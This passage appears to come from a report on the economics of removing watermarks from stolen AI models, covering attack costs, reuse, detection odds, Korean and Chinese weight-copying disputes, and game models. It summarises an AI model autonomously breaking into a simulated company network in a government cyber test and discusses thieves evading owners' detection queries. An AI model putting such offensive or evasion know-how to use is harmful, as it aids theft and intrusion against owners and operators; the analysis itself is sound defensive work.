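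But the distance doesn't measure how much money or time an attack takes. In a network with ten million weights, adding 0.001 to each one moves the network a distance of √10,000,000 × 0.001, or about 3.2. A computer can do this in a fraction of a second. If the certificate covers distances up to 3, this change exceeds the limit. The mark may still be there, but the certificate no longer guarantees it.

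A large distance doesn't imply a loss of quality either. Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, can move the weights a long way without changing any of the network's answers. Lukas and colleagues used such a reordering to defeat one of the eleven schemes they tested, at negligible cost. Distance is also a poor measure of removal. A mark that the owner reads from the answers would survive the same reordering, and a thief who screens queries to avoid detection doesn't move the weights at all.

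Christ and colleagues' proof comes closer to giving a cost because it relates distance to lost quality, which is part of C. To calculate C, the owner would still have to estimate what the lost quality is worth to the thief and how much it would cost to learn what the proof assumes the thief doesn't know about the original weights.

### Counting people's time

The $10 that Lukas and colleagues reported covers processor time but not labour. If an engineer paid $100 an hour needs two weeks, or 80 hours, to get the attack working, labour adds $8,000. Training takes labour too, so T must also include it. If the same engineer would need four weeks to train the network from scratch, C is $8,010 and T is $16,043. The ratio of C to T rises from 23% to 50%, and the saving rises from $33 to $8,033. These labour figures are invented, but for small networks almost any realistic labour cost would exceed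 the computing cost. Published attack code reduces the labour the thief needs.

AI systems can now do some kinds of skilled attack work at a measurable price. In December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network, in all 12 attempts. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute spent five months building the network and expected no model released in 2026 to break in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

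The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection but no security staff, and one of its standard Windows defences was off. It was also smaller and simpler than most real company networks. A setup error let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer machines. But the models had no login credentials, and Mathur adds in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that they worked without internet access.

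The $168 is the price of a break-in rather than of removing a watermark, so it can't stand in for C. It is still closer to Schechter's definition than what most watermark experiments measure. The models received only a goal, and the network had no deliberately planted weakness, so the price covers finding a method as well as using it. It doesn't cover the staff who set up the test. Because it is a median, a few expensive runs could make the expected cost higher. The institute described the results as a minimum of what the models can do, which makes the price an upper bound under those conditions. The fastest run cost about $50, according to Engadget.

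An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every attempt at the same network. Treating its failures as a lower bound would have been wrong as soon as the next model arrived. The same could happen to a watermark whose strength depends on the price of expert time. If an AI agent could do the engineer's 80 hours of work for $168, removal in the example above would cost $178 instead of $8,010. If an agent could also manage the training, T would fall too, but the thief would no longer need an engineer to remove the mark.

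## Allowing for attacks that are reused and shared

Someone who spends months working out how to remove one watermark can use the same attack on the next model, and so can anyone who gets hold of the code. The cost of removal therefore depends on how many models share the cost of development. Let K be the cost of developing an attack, and let m be the cost of applying it to one model, including computing, data, adaptation and lost quality. If the attack works on n models, the average cost of removal is

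C = K/n + m.

The following figures are illustrative, with K = $900,000 and m = $20,000.

| Models | Total cost | Cost per model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $920,000 | $920,000 |
| 10 | $1,100,000 | $110,000 |
| 50 | $1,900,000 | $38,000 |
| 1,000 | $20,900,000 | $20,900 |

An owner who relies on the cost figure for one model overstates the cost to a thief with fifty models by a factor of 24. Schechter explicitly excluded this case when comparing cost to break with the value of a single theft.

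The average cost per target can also mislead, by making a target seem too expensive to attack when adding it to an existing attack would be profitable. Chosen Plaintext, a cryptography blog, gives the example of an attack that costs $1 million against one target and $1.01 million against two. The average for two is $505,000, but an attacker who is already going after a $10 million target pays only $10,000 more to include one worth $100,000. In the watermark example, suppose that removing the mark from a small model is worth $30,000 to a thief, which is less than the $38,000 average for fifty models. A thief who has already developed the attack for other models pays only m and gains $10,000.

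K matters when the thief decides whether to develop the attack. If each removal is worth $60,000, the thief keeps $40,000 after paying m and needs 23 models to recover the $900,000.

Cryptographers usually avoid this calculation by making even the first break unaffordable. Chosen Plaintext recommends doing so wherever possible, and describes a popular method of agreeing on encryption keys that didn't meet this standard. An attacker could spend an estimated few hundred million dollars on one computation and then decrypt any connection that relied on the same published numbers, which hundreds of thousands of websites shared. The owner of a watermark can't make the first break unaffordable in this way, because an attacker never has to pay more than T, the cost of retraining, for an unmarked model.

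The value of m may not be constant either. Fruböse and Hetzel (2026), in *The Cost of Repetition*, model attacks whose cost changes with repetition. In their model of learning by experience, each doubling of the number of attacks typically makes the next one 10 to 25% cheaper. At that rate, an m of $20,000 would fall to between about $8,400 and $14,600 by the eighth model attacked. Costs can also rise with repetition, for instance when a growing team spends more time coordinating.

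The cheapest method may also change with n. Suppose a thief could remove each mark by hand for $100,000, with no development cost. Working by hand would be cheaper for up to eleven models, and developing the automated attack would be cheaper for twelve or more. An estimate of C should therefore state how many models the attacker is likely to have.

### What a reusable attack is worth

Schechter and Smith calculate the value of an attack to a serial thief, who robs one victim after another by the same method. In the simplest version, the thief has an unlimited supply of equally attractive victims. As before, the expected profit from one theft, g, is the expected loot minus the expected fine.

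Each theft also has a chance d of exposing the method to the defenders, who then patch the flaw. If the method stays secret, the thief is back at the starting point with an attack as valuable as before. The value of the attack, E, is therefore the profit from one theft plus the chance of keeping the method times E again:

E = g + (1 − d)E, which gives E = g/d.

If the success rate is 0.8, the loot is 10, the conviction rate is 0.05 and the fine is 40, in any unit of money, then g = 0.8 × 10 − 0.05 × 40 = 6. With a 0.2 chance of exposure, the thief can expect five thefts before the flaw is patched, so the attack is worth 30. Lowering that chance to 0.05 raises the expected number of thefts to twenty and the attack's worth to 120.

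A rational thief would pay up to E to develop or buy the attack, so E can be compared with K. At K = 50, development would lose money in the first case and make a large profit in the second. The formula leaves out the cost of carrying out each theft, which should be subtracted from g. If m is 1, the values fall to 25 and 100.

The value of 120 is at the limit of what the model allows. Schechter and Smith assume that convicting a thief also reveals the method, so exposure can't be less likely than conviction. With both probabilities at 0.05, defenders learn the method only when they convict the thief.

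The formula suggests that defenders gain a lot by detecting attack methods, even when they can't catch the attackers. Doubling the fine reduces a value of 30 to 20, while doubling the chance of exposure reduces it to 15.

Schechter and Smith also consider a thief who attacks many targets at once and loses all the loot if caught. If each extra target adds one percentage point to the chance of being caught, the expected haul peaks at about 50 targets. The thief then has a 50% chance of keeping the loot, so the average haul is 25 targets' worth. The same risk could limit someone who sells many cleaned models, if one complaint would lead investigators to the rest. K/n would then stop falling well before n reached the number of models the attack could clean.

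### Patching a mark that a thief already has

Owners can't patch a marked model that a thief already has, so d in the serial-thief formula is effectively zero for stolen copies. The formula divides by d and assumes an endless supply of targets, so it would give the attack infinite value. But a thief with N copies can gain at most N × g, where g is now the expected gain from removing one mark after paying m. With 20 copies and g = 6, the maximum is 120, however quickly the owner discovers the attack. The original formula still applies to models the thief hasn't stolen yet, with d as the chance that owners discover the attack and change their marks.

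If an attack only hides a mark, as Yan and colleagues' does, the owner can still improve the test to recognise the mark. Attacks that hide a mark therefore lose much more value when exposed than attacks that erase it.

Film studios had a similar problem with AACS, the encryption system for HD-DVD and Blu-ray discs. Each player contained secret keys, and the system's administrators could blacklist a leaked key so that new discs would reject it. The leaked key still worked on discs already sold. *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007), a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, reports that the first discs to reject the leaked keys arrived about three months after the first player key appeared online, partly because manufacturers were contractually entitled to ninety days' notice. Days before those discs officially went on sale, the company SlySoft updated its copying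 software to handle them. It had apparently taken a key from another player and kept it secret until the administrators had blacklisted all the others.

Another post in the series, Princeton CITP's *AACS*, models this contest. It assumes that attackers break a new player at random intervals and that a disc's value declines after release. The attacker does best by holding back each new break for a while after a blacklisting, so that more discs are on sale when the attack begins. The studios then keep a share of the value that perfect protection would have added, approximately equal to

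time between breaks ÷ (time between breaks + commercial lifetime of a disc).

If attackers need four weeks for each break and a disc's lifetime is 26 weeks, the studios keep about 13% of their revenue. If each break takes two years, they keep 80%. These percentages don't carry over directly to watermarks, because the attacker in the disc model wants to destroy the studios' revenue, while someone who steals an AI model usually wants to make money. But it still matters how long an attack takes compared with how long the stolen model stays valuable. For example, a removal attack that takes a year to develop is worth little if free alternatives will match the model in six months.

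The incentive to keep an attack secret probably carries over to model watermarks too. Owners may change their marks once a removal method is revealed, so a thief who plans to steal later releases has a reason to keep the method secret, but someone with one stolen copy and no further plans does not.

Computer criminals seem to reuse attacks for as long as they work. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, studied attacks that the security company Symantec recorded on more than a million computers. When similar machines were attacked 1,000 days apart, both attacks used the same exploit about 20% of the time. Allodi and colleagues argue that exploits are expensive to develop but cheap to keep running, so criminals wait to replace an exploit until patches have made it unprofitable.

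The main exception supports Allodi and colleagues' explanation. Attackers used two exploits against the same version of Internet Explorer, but the second was largely a rearrangement of the first one's code, so it cost almost nothing to develop. Allodi and colleagues acknowledge that a shortage of skilled developers could also produce slow turnover. If they are right about costs, removal attacks should stay in use even longer than software exploits, because stolen copies of a model will never be patched.

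### How far one attack carries over

Attacks on AACS differed greatly in how many discs they could decrypt. According to Princeton CITP, publishing the key to one title let people decrypt only that title. A player's device keys could decrypt every disc the player could play. In February 2007, someone using the name Arnezami published a processing key that, according to Princeton CITP, could apparently decrypt all existing discs.

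Attacks on watermarks also vary in how widely they can be reused. Learning one owner's secret queries helps a thief remove the mark from that owner's model and probably from no other. Using a different secret key for each model therefore limits the reuse of attacks that depend on knowing the key. But many attacks don't require the key, including Zhang and colleagues' attack on language models and the transfer learning that Lukas and colleagues tested on image classifiers.

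Differences in architecture provide some protection, mainly by raising m. A method developed for image classifiers may need substantial changes before it works on a language model, and a larger network needs more computing even with the same method. If an attack retrains the network, m grows with the size of the model, so reuse reduces the total by a smaller proportion for large models than for small ones.

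Using different marking schemes could limit reuse more. *Attack Once, Compromise All?* (Hetzel, Nemes and Müller-Quade, 2026) compares two ways of checking that an encryption key belongs to the right person. If everyone relies on one central authority, stealing its signing key exposes everyone. In a network where users vouch for one another, stealing the best-connected user's key would directly affect 965 of 39,796 participants, or 2.4%. A marking scheme used by every developer would resemble the central authority, because one successful attack could threaten all of their models.

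Variety doesn't make any individual mark stronger, though. An unusual scheme may escape existing attacks and still be one that a competent attacker can remove in a week. Chosen Plaintext makes a similar objection to giving each website its own numbers for the key exchange described above, because attacking further sites then takes more work but each site is still weak.

Engineers who design copy protection call this danger "break once, run everywhere". In a 2002 exchange about Palladium, a proposed security system for personal computers, Peter Biddle argued that the design resisted such attacks because each machine protected its own secret with its own key, so breaking into one would reveal nothing about the next. Wagner (2002), in *Re: Cryptogram: Palladium Only for DRM*, replied that resistance depended on the application. If every machine holds the same film, for example, a pirate can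 share it after breaking into only one.

A cleaned model can spread in the same way. Once a thief removes the mark from a copy and posts that copy online, everyone who downloads it gets a usable model without paying K or m. Unique keys in other companies' models do not prevent this. Giving each customer a differently marked copy doesn't either, because a thief needs to clean only one of them.

### What published tools do to the next attacker's cost

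For example, attackers recently published a reusable method for breaking Denuvo, a copy-protection system for PC games. They had traditionally analysed and patched each game separately, which could take months, according to TorrentFreak's *Game Pirates Beat Denuvo with Hypervisor Bypasses*. Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass* reports that apparently only two people were actively cracking Denuvo between 2020 and 2025, and that most protected games remained uncracked.

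In December 2025, a group called MKDev published a working bypass for one game and documented the method. The bypass runs beneath Windows and gives false answers to Denuvo's checks, leaving most of the game unchanged. Other groups adapted it, and pirated copies of some major games appeared within hours of release. When Maruccia wrote *Denuvo may have reached the end*, cracked or bypassed copies of almost every known Denuvo-protected PC game were available, with the possible exception of a few virtual-reality titles.

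MKDev had already done much of the work counted in K, so later attackers didn't have to repeat it. The reports don't include prices, but the fall from months to hours suggests that the next attacker's labour cost dropped by well over 90%. Some of the burden moved to the players, who had to turn off important security features and, on some computers, accept poor performance. A thief who screens out a watermark owner's queries likewise leaves the protection in place and accepts some inconvenience.

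Irdeto, Denuvo's owner, responded with technical changes and lawsuits. VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026) covers Irdeto's case against Voices38, who had continued to crack games individually. In *Causa di Irdeto, DenuvOwO chiude i battenti*, Tagliaferri reports that a leading bypass group closed after legal action, but new cracks kept appearing. Suing the people who developed an attack doesn't restore K for others who already have the method.

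The years of delay were still valuable to game publishers. Tom's Hardware describes a University of North Carolina study in which cracked games earned about 20% less in their first 12 weeks. After three months, a crack made almost no difference to revenue. A watermark can also be worth having if attackers don't defeat it until the model is no longer valuable.

Public tools for removing watermarks already exist. With *REFIT*'s released code, for example, another attacker can skip much of the work of designing and programming the method, but still has to find suitable data, pay for computing and adapt the settings to the stolen model. The released code therefore reduces K substantially and m much less.

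In the illustrative example, suppose published code reduces K from $900,000 to the $50,000 it costs to learn and adapt the code. A thief with one model now pays $70,000 instead of $920,000, which is 92% less. A thief with fifty pays $21,000 per model instead of $38,000, or 45% less. Publication therefore helps the one-off thief most, since that thief could not spread the development cost over several models.

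Publishing an attack also helps owners, because they can test new marks against it before releasing a model. In the serial-thief formula, publication raises the chance of exposure to 1 for future releases. It helps much less when thieves already have an owner's marked model.

### Frontier models and small commercial models

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) distinguishes scalable attacks, whose total cost hardly depends on the number of victims, from targeted attacks, which require effort for each victim. Scalable attacks reach far more people, so a targeted attacker has to find victims worth much more than average. Herley's later paper, *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, defines an attack as scalable if attacking twice as many targets costs much less than twice as much.

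By that definition, the same removal attack can be scalable for a few models and not for many. In the example, going from one model to two raises the total cost by 2%, from $920,000 to $940,000. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 raises it by 96%, because the per-model cost m, paid once for each model, then makes up almost all of the total.

A frontier model is a likely target for a targeted attack because a single one is very valuable and the companies that have one are well known. The thief doesn't need fifty victims to recover K. In the earlier example, a thief facing an expected penalty of $9 million would pay up to that amount for perfect removal, and so would make the same decision whether removal costs $920,000 or $38,000. The owner should compare the full K + m with what this one model is worth to the thief, and should expect m to be far above $20,000 if removal involves retraining.

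Thousands of small commercial models look more like the victims of a scalable attack. If the expected penalty for using one marked copy is $50,000, a thief who has to develop the attack alone will keep the mark, but one who can clean fifty copies at $38,000 each will remove it. The fifty copies needn't belong to the same thief, since a developer could sell the attack to fifty thieves with one model each. Allodi and colleagues note that mass attackers seldom develop their own methods and usually take them from a shared pool, which includes underground markets. The owner of a small model should therefore assume that a thief may pay little more than m.

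Mass theft can be unprofitable even when removal is cheap, because a thief also has to obtain each model, decide whether it is worth cleaning, and find customers for it. Herley points out that choosing targets is hard when few are worthwhile. If one target in 10,000 is profitable and the attacker needs one success in 20 attempts, he must find a sign that is 500 times more common among profitable targets than among the rest. Selling can be difficult too. Herley cites a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 and apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million.

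These costs protect small models, but AI may reduce them. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that if AI substantially lowers the cost of each successful attack, smaller organisations will become viable targets for sophisticated operations. Hetzel and colleagues similarly suggest that AI may make personalised attacks profitable at scale. If an AI agent could adapt a removal attack to each new model and cut m from $20,000 to $2,000, the average cost for fifty models would fall only from $38,000 to $20,000. But a thief who already had the attack would profit from removing any mark with an expected penalty above $2,000.

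## Estimating the chance and cost of being caught

A stolen model works just as well with a watermark in it, so the mark deters a thief only if the owner can find it and impose a penalty. The expected penalty, pF, therefore depends on investigators and courts as well as on the mark.

### Recording a theft instead of preventing it

Saltzer and Schroeder called this kind of protection compromise recording, a principle they borrowed from physical security along with work factor. Under this principle, a mechanism that reliably records a loss can replace a more elaborate one that prevents it. In one of their examples, a flimsy file cabinet has an unbreakable padlock. A thief can easily get at the papers, but only by damaging the cabinet, so the next person to use it will notice. In another, a commander who learns that the enemy has stolen a tactical plan can make it worthless by drawing up a new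 one.

The owner of a stolen model has no such remedy and needs somebody to punish the thief, because the weights are just as useful to the thief after the owner discovers the theft.

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder thought computer systems rarely used compromise recording because nobody could guarantee that the owner would discover a break-in, and a clever attacker could undo the record. Smith found that it had since become standard practice in the form of event logs and audits. A company can keep these logs on a separate machine that an intruder may never reach. Saltzer and Schroeder's doubts still apply to watermarks, however, because a watermark is inside the stolen copy, where the thief can work on it indefinitely.

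### What Becker's model requires

To apply Becker's model of crime, an owner needs a value for p, the chance of punishment. Becker measured p as the share of offences that end in conviction. Nobody knows how many models thieves have stolen, so an owner must instead estimate p from the steps that lead to a penalty.

Becker converted every punishment into money, including prison, which he valued by the earnings and freedom an offender loses. For a company that steals a model, F includes damages, legal costs, cancelled contracts and harm to its reputation.

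Catching more offenders takes more police and court time, while a larger fine costs society little because it only transfers money. This is why Becker's model favours severe penalties imposed with a low probability. The owner of an AI model can't make this choice as a lawmaker can, because the owner pays for much of the investigation and a court usually sets the penalty. A licence gives the owner some control over the penalty, since the contract can specify one for misuse, if courts will enforce it.

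### From suspicion to punishment

Five things have to happen before a thief suffers a penalty:

1. The owner notices a suspect model.
2. The owner gets enough access to test it.
3. The test result passes the threshold for finding the mark.
4. A court or platform accepts the result.
5. Someone enforces the penalty.

Suppose the chances are 0.5 for noticing, 0.6 for access, 0.9 for the test, and 0.5 for acceptance and enforcement together. Each is the chance of success once the earlier steps have succeeded. Then

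p = 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.135.

In the earlier invented example, the penalty F was $30 million and the owner needed an expected penalty of $20 million to deter the thief. With p at 0.135, the expected penalty is only about $4 million. F would have to be about $148 million to bring the expected penalty up to $20 million.

| Step | Chance now | p if the chance rises by 0.1 | p if the step always succeeds |
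|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 0.5 | 0.162 | 0.27 |
| Access | 0.6 | 0.158 | 0.225 |
| Test | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Acceptance and enforcement | 0.5 | 0.162 | 0.27 |

The owner gains most from improving the weakest steps. Always noticing a stolen copy would double p, while a test that never missed one would raise p only to 0.15. Watermark designers work mainly on the test, which has the least room for improvement in this example. The best choice also depends on what each improvement costs. Raising the chance of noticing from 0.5 to 0.6 adds about $0.8 million to the thief's expected penalty and may cost much less than winning more lawsuits.

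Model developers may be able to help one another notice theft by sharing information about suspicious services. Schechter and Smith argue that a victim known for sharing information is a less attractive target, because its leads may help catch the thief at a later theft even if they don't help the victim directly.

Removing the mark lowers the chance that the test succeeds, but the owner may still notice the model and query it. If removal cuts the test's chance of success from 0.9 to 0.1, the chance of punishment, r, falls from 0.135 to 0.015. The thief's expected penalty falls by 0.12 × $30 million = $3.6 million, which is the most the thief would pay for removal. If the owner has other evidence of copying that would succeed half the time without the mark, r falls only to 0.075 and removal is worth $1.8 million.

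An owner who averages each chance over all thieves before multiplying can get the wrong answer. Suppose half of all thieves sell access openly, so the owner always notices them and can always query their models. The other half use the model privately, and the owner never notices them or gets access. The average chance is 0.5 for noticing and 0.5 for access, which multiply to 0.25. But the owner both notices and can query half of the thieves, so the correct average is 0.5. Even that average doesn't describe any individual thief, since the chance is 1 for an open seller and 0 for a private user.

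### Missed copies and false accusations

The chance that the test succeeds depends on how much of the mark the owner requires before calling a model a copy. Lowering this threshold lets the owner detect more damaged marks but also makes them more likely to accuse honest developers.

Consider a test with 100 secret pictures and ten possible labels. An unmarked network gives each picture its preset label one time in ten by luck, so it scores about 10. Suppose a thief has weakened the mark in a stolen copy so that it gives each preset label one time in four and scores about 25. If the pictures are independent, the error rates are:

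| Matches required | Honest models accused | Stolen copies missed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4% | 1% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 10% |
| 25 | about 0.001% | 46% |

The right threshold depends on how many honest models the owner tests. Suppose the owner tests 1,000 services and five of them run stolen copies. At a threshold of 16, the owner catches nearly all five but also accuses about 40 honest companies, so only one accusation in nine is correct. At 20, the owner accuses about two honest companies and catches four or five thieves. At 25, the owner almost never accuses an honest company but misses nearly half the copies. A lower threshold may be useful for deciding which services to investigate, if the owner gathers better evidence before making a public accusation.

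Testing with more pictures reduces both kinds of error. With 400 pictures and a threshold of 68 matches, the chance of each falls below one in 10,000. But a long series of strange pictures also gives a thief more opportunity to recognise the test and block it.

False accusations also weaken deterrence. If an honest developer has a chance q of being punished by mistake, training a new model carries an expected penalty of qF. Stealing a model instead raises the expected penalty by only (p − q)F. The effect is small when q is 0.1%, but it matters if courts often convict the wrong companies.

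### Three disputes over copied weights

A dispute in South Korea in January 2026 shows how a similarity score can mislead. The government was supporting several groups of companies to build a national AI model. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, Seokhyun Ko, the head of another Korean company, wrote on LinkedIn on 1 January that Upstage had derived its Solar Open 100B from the Chinese model GLM-4.5-Air. He cited a similarity of up to 96.8% between the two models' LayerNorm weights, which rescale the values passing through a layer.

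The measure was cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The lists (0.9, 1.1) and (1.1, 0.9) have a cosine similarity of 0.98 because all their numbers are close to 1, even though one list rises and the other falls. Subtracting 1 from each number lowers the similarity to −1, the lowest possible score. Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, a correction from the accuser's own company, explains that LayerNorm weights in many language models are mostly positive and close together. Even a similarity of 0.99 therefore means little without scores for other pairs of models to compare it with.

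Upstage responded the next day. Digital Today reports that its chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, presented training logs and checkpoints, which are saved copies of a partly trained model, to about 70 people from industry and government. About 2,000 more watched online. According to Asia Business Daily, Kim pointed out that the weights in question made up only about 0.0004% of the model, or roughly 400,000 out of 100 billion. The accuser apologised, and Upstage suffered no penalty. Upstage had not copied, and it could show this quickly because it had kept records of its training.

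A few days later, Naver Cloud, another company in the project, faced a similar accusation that proved correct. Newsspace (2026) reports that Naver admitted using the vision encoder from Qwen, a model by the Chinese company Alibaba, after a comparison found the two encoders 99.51% similar. Naver had not disguised the weights, and the government found that it had used them unmodified, according to Asia Business Daily. Qwen is open source, so this wasn't theft, but the project required companies to train their models from scratch. Naver argued that it had its own encoder and had made little use of Qwen's, but it sent this explanation too late for the government to consider.

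The ministry removed Naver from the competition in mid-January. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) reports that the company accepted the decision and declined to appeal or reapply. The government didn't need to go to court, because it could stop supporting the company. But the damage to Naver's standing seems to have been limited. In September, a group led by Naver Cloud beat one led by SK Telecom to win another government project, a model for cybersecurity (The Korea Times, 2026).

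The third dispute is closer to the theft of a model. In June 2020, Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, launched an effect that turned people in live video into cartoon characters. Less than two months later, Yiruike added a very similar effect to its B612 app. Douyin sued, accusing Yiruike of copying the structure and weights of Douyin's model.

The main evidence appears in *科技法治典型案例集*, a casebook from 中共北京市委全面依法治市委员会办公室, a Beijing Communist Party office that oversees legal policy. The two effects produced the same style, facial details and flaws. Technical experts then compared the models and found a close match in their structure, layer data, resolution and activation functions (the rules that turn a unit's input into its output). Yiruike claimed that an outside developer had built its model independently, but couldn't produce adequate training records. Neither the casebook nor the published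 court summaries mention a watermark or any attempt to disguise the similarity.

The first court ordered Yiruike to pay 1.5 million yuan in damages and 100,000 yuan in costs, about a third of the more than 5 million Douyin had asked for. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld the decision on 31 March 2025, more than four and a half years after Yiruike launched its effect. At a discount rate of 10% a year, 1.6 million yuan paid then was worth about 1 million at the launch. A company that considered copying a similar model and put p at 0.135 would expect to pay 216,000 yuan before discounting.

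The Douyin case also suggests a use for white-box watermarks. Douyin first pointed to similarities that any user could see, and the court then arranged for experts to compare the models. An owner could likewise use the suspect model's outputs to raise a suspicion, then check for a white-box mark to confirm it, if the court can make the defendant hand over the weights.

These three disputes probably make copying look easier to detect than it is, because anyone who compared the outputs or weights could see the similarities. A well-disguised copy may never lead to a dispute. Watermarks could be more useful for detecting such copies, but none of these disputes tested one.

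### Legal claims and remedies

Douyin won under Article 2 of China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law, a general rule against dishonest competition. National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) explains that the court protected the model under this law but not under copyright law. Douyin had to show that:

- it had invested in the model and gained a commercial advantage from it
- Yiruike had used the model's structure and weights
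- that use was dishonest and harmed Douyin, fair competition and consumers

Douyin didn't need direct evidence that Yiruike had taken the weights. According to China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* (2025), the appeal court found it highly probable that Yiruike had copied Douyin's model because Yiruike probably had access to it, the two models were very similar, and Yiruike could not prove independent development. A watermark would have strengthened the evidence of copying but wouldn't have helped to show access or rule out independent development.

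The Supreme People's Court chose the case as one of its "typical cases", which it publishes to make Chinese courts' decisions more consistent, so other owners may be able to rely on the same argument. The argument may not work as well against a thief in another market, because the judges gave weight to the two effects competing for the same users. The Beijing casebook's commentary also warns against extending the law to cover every new technology and says that courts should allow similarities that come from public research or legitimate improvements.

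Trade secret law could lead to larger awards. In another case on the Supreme People's Court's list, former employees of a compressor manufacturer had set up competing companies and used its design software and data. The court ordered them to stop and awarded about 166 million yuan, more than 100 times what Douyin received. It held two of the founders personally liable for the full amount. The case did not involve AI, but an employee who leaves with a company's model weights is in a similar position. Personal liability would make it harder to avoid F by emptying a company's bank account.

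An owner who publishes a model's weights will probably be unable to claim them as a trade secret. In a case from the same Beijing casebook, the owner of a collection of speech recordings couldn't claim a trade secret because it had already put the recordings online. It still won 100,000 yuan and 2,300 yuan in costs for unfair competition, because the defendant had broken the terms of the open licence. The court also accepted an official data registration certificate as initial evidence, which the defendant could rebut, that the owner held the data and had collected it lawfully. A dated record of a watermark might help an owner similarly, though the court did not consider one.

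In the United States, owners would probably rely on trade secret law too. Courts there can award damages and order a thief to stop, but only if the owner took reasonable steps to keep the weights secret.

### Thieves who cheat only if they are unlikely to be caught

Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries* proposes a formal cryptographic model of a covert adversary, who is willing to cheat but doesn't want to be caught, such as a company or institution that would be badly hurt by the embarrassment. The paper studies several parties who want to calculate something from their private data without revealing the data to one another. Earlier work usually assumed either that the parties would follow the rules while trying to learn what they could, or that they might do anything at all. Protecting against the second kind of party took a lot of computation.

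Their definition includes a deterrence factor, ε, between 0 and 1. Apart from a negligible error, it requires that

chance of catching a cheater ≥ ε × chance that the cheater succeeds.

The requirement is relative to how often a party cheats, because some parties cheat only occasionally. If a party cheats in only 1% of runs, the others can't catch it in half of all runs. With ε at 0.5, they have to catch it in at least 0.5% of all runs.

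In one of their methods, one party prepares two scrambled copies of the calculation. The other opens and inspects one at random, then uses the unopened one. If the first party has tampered with one copy, the second has a one-in-two chance of opening it. If there are ten copies and the second party opens nine, the chance rises to nine in ten. The parties can therefore raise ε by preparing and checking more copies.

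The idea fits an established company better than a model of an attacker limited only by cost does. If removing a mark costs $5 million and the thief has $10 million, an attacker limited only by cost will remove it. But with p at 0.135, r at 0.015 and F at $30 million, removal reduces the expected penalty by only $3.6 million, so a thief who weighs the risk won't pay for it. That thief will either leave the mark in or not steal the model, depending on the alternatives. Naver's decision not to appeal is also consistent with a company that cares about its reputation, although Naver may simply have expected to lose.

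Whether a thief is deterred depends on the size of the penalty as well as on ε, so a covert adversary with nothing to lose is no easier to deter than any other thief.

A watermark also can't guarantee a value of ε as Aumann and Lindell's methods can. Their guarantee covers every strategy a cheater could feasibly carry out, because the checks are part of a procedure that all parties have to follow. A model thief doesn't have to take part in any test, and can remove the mark or hide the model. If the thief can afford removal, the owner can count on only a 0.015 chance of detection, not 0.135. If the thief uses the model in secret, the chance may be close to zero.

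Aumann and Lindell's strongest definition also ensures that a cheater who is caught learns nothing. But a model thief may have used the copy for years before being caught, as Yiruike did with its effect, so F has to include enough to take back the profits from that use.

Their requirement that honest parties almost never be accused does carry over well to watermarks. Without it, a real cheater could blame a fault in the procedure. A thief could make the same excuse in court if the owner's test had already accused several innocent companies. Later versions of the idea also let outsiders check the evidence of cheating. For a watermark, that would mean a test that a judge could repeat without trusting the owner.

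## Judging published game models of watermarking and removal

The decision rule takes the watermark and the removal attack as given, but the owner chooses how to mark the model, the thief chooses how to attack it, and each one's best choice depends on the other's. Game theory studies such choices. A game lists the players, each player's options, and a payoff for each player under every combination of choices. An equilibrium is a combination in which no player could gain by changing only their own choice. Suppose an owner can hide a mark in either of two layers, and a thief has time to damage only one. If the owner always used the first layer, the thief would attack it, and the owner would then prefer the second. In the only equilibrium, each uses a mixed strategy, which means choosing at random, and gives the two layers equal chances. The thief then succeeds half the time.

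### Removal as success or failure

Lukas and colleagues used a game to choose settings for their tests of eleven watermarking schemes. Every scheme and attack has adjustable settings, and badly chosen ones can make a mark look weaker or stronger than it is. They ran each attack setting against each mark setting and tabulated the results. The thief's payoff is the accuracy of the resulting model if removal succeeds and zero if it fails. Success depends on the same detection thresholds and five-point limit on lost accuracy as in the tests. The game is zero-sum, so the owner loses what the thief gains.

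This is a sensible way to compare schemes, because if an attack succeeds even against the owner's best setting, the scheme itself is weak, not just badly configured. The same method can test a less capable thief. When Lukas and colleagues allowed only attacks that modify the stolen network, the attacks still removed every mark except one on ImageNet.

The payoff is a poor measure of profit, however. The marked CIFAR-10 models were about 94.2% accurate, so a successful attack usually scores between 89.2 and 94.2 and a failed one scores 0. The payoff therefore reflects little more than whether removal worked. A copy that still carries the mark has no value in the game, although using such a copy was worth $41 million to the thief in the earlier invented example. The payoff also leaves out running time, so a 23-hour attack and a 100-hour attack score the same if they produce equally accurate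 models. Lukas and colleagues assume that the thief has unlimited computing power but too little labelled data to train from scratch, so the payoff omits the thief's main alternative.

Making the game zero-sum means that damage to the owner's own model counts as a gain for the owner, because a copy stolen from a less accurate model will usually be less accurate too. One scheme reduced the ImageNet network's accuracy by more than three points before any attack. Lukas and colleagues measured this damage and said owners want to minimise it, but they left it out of the game.

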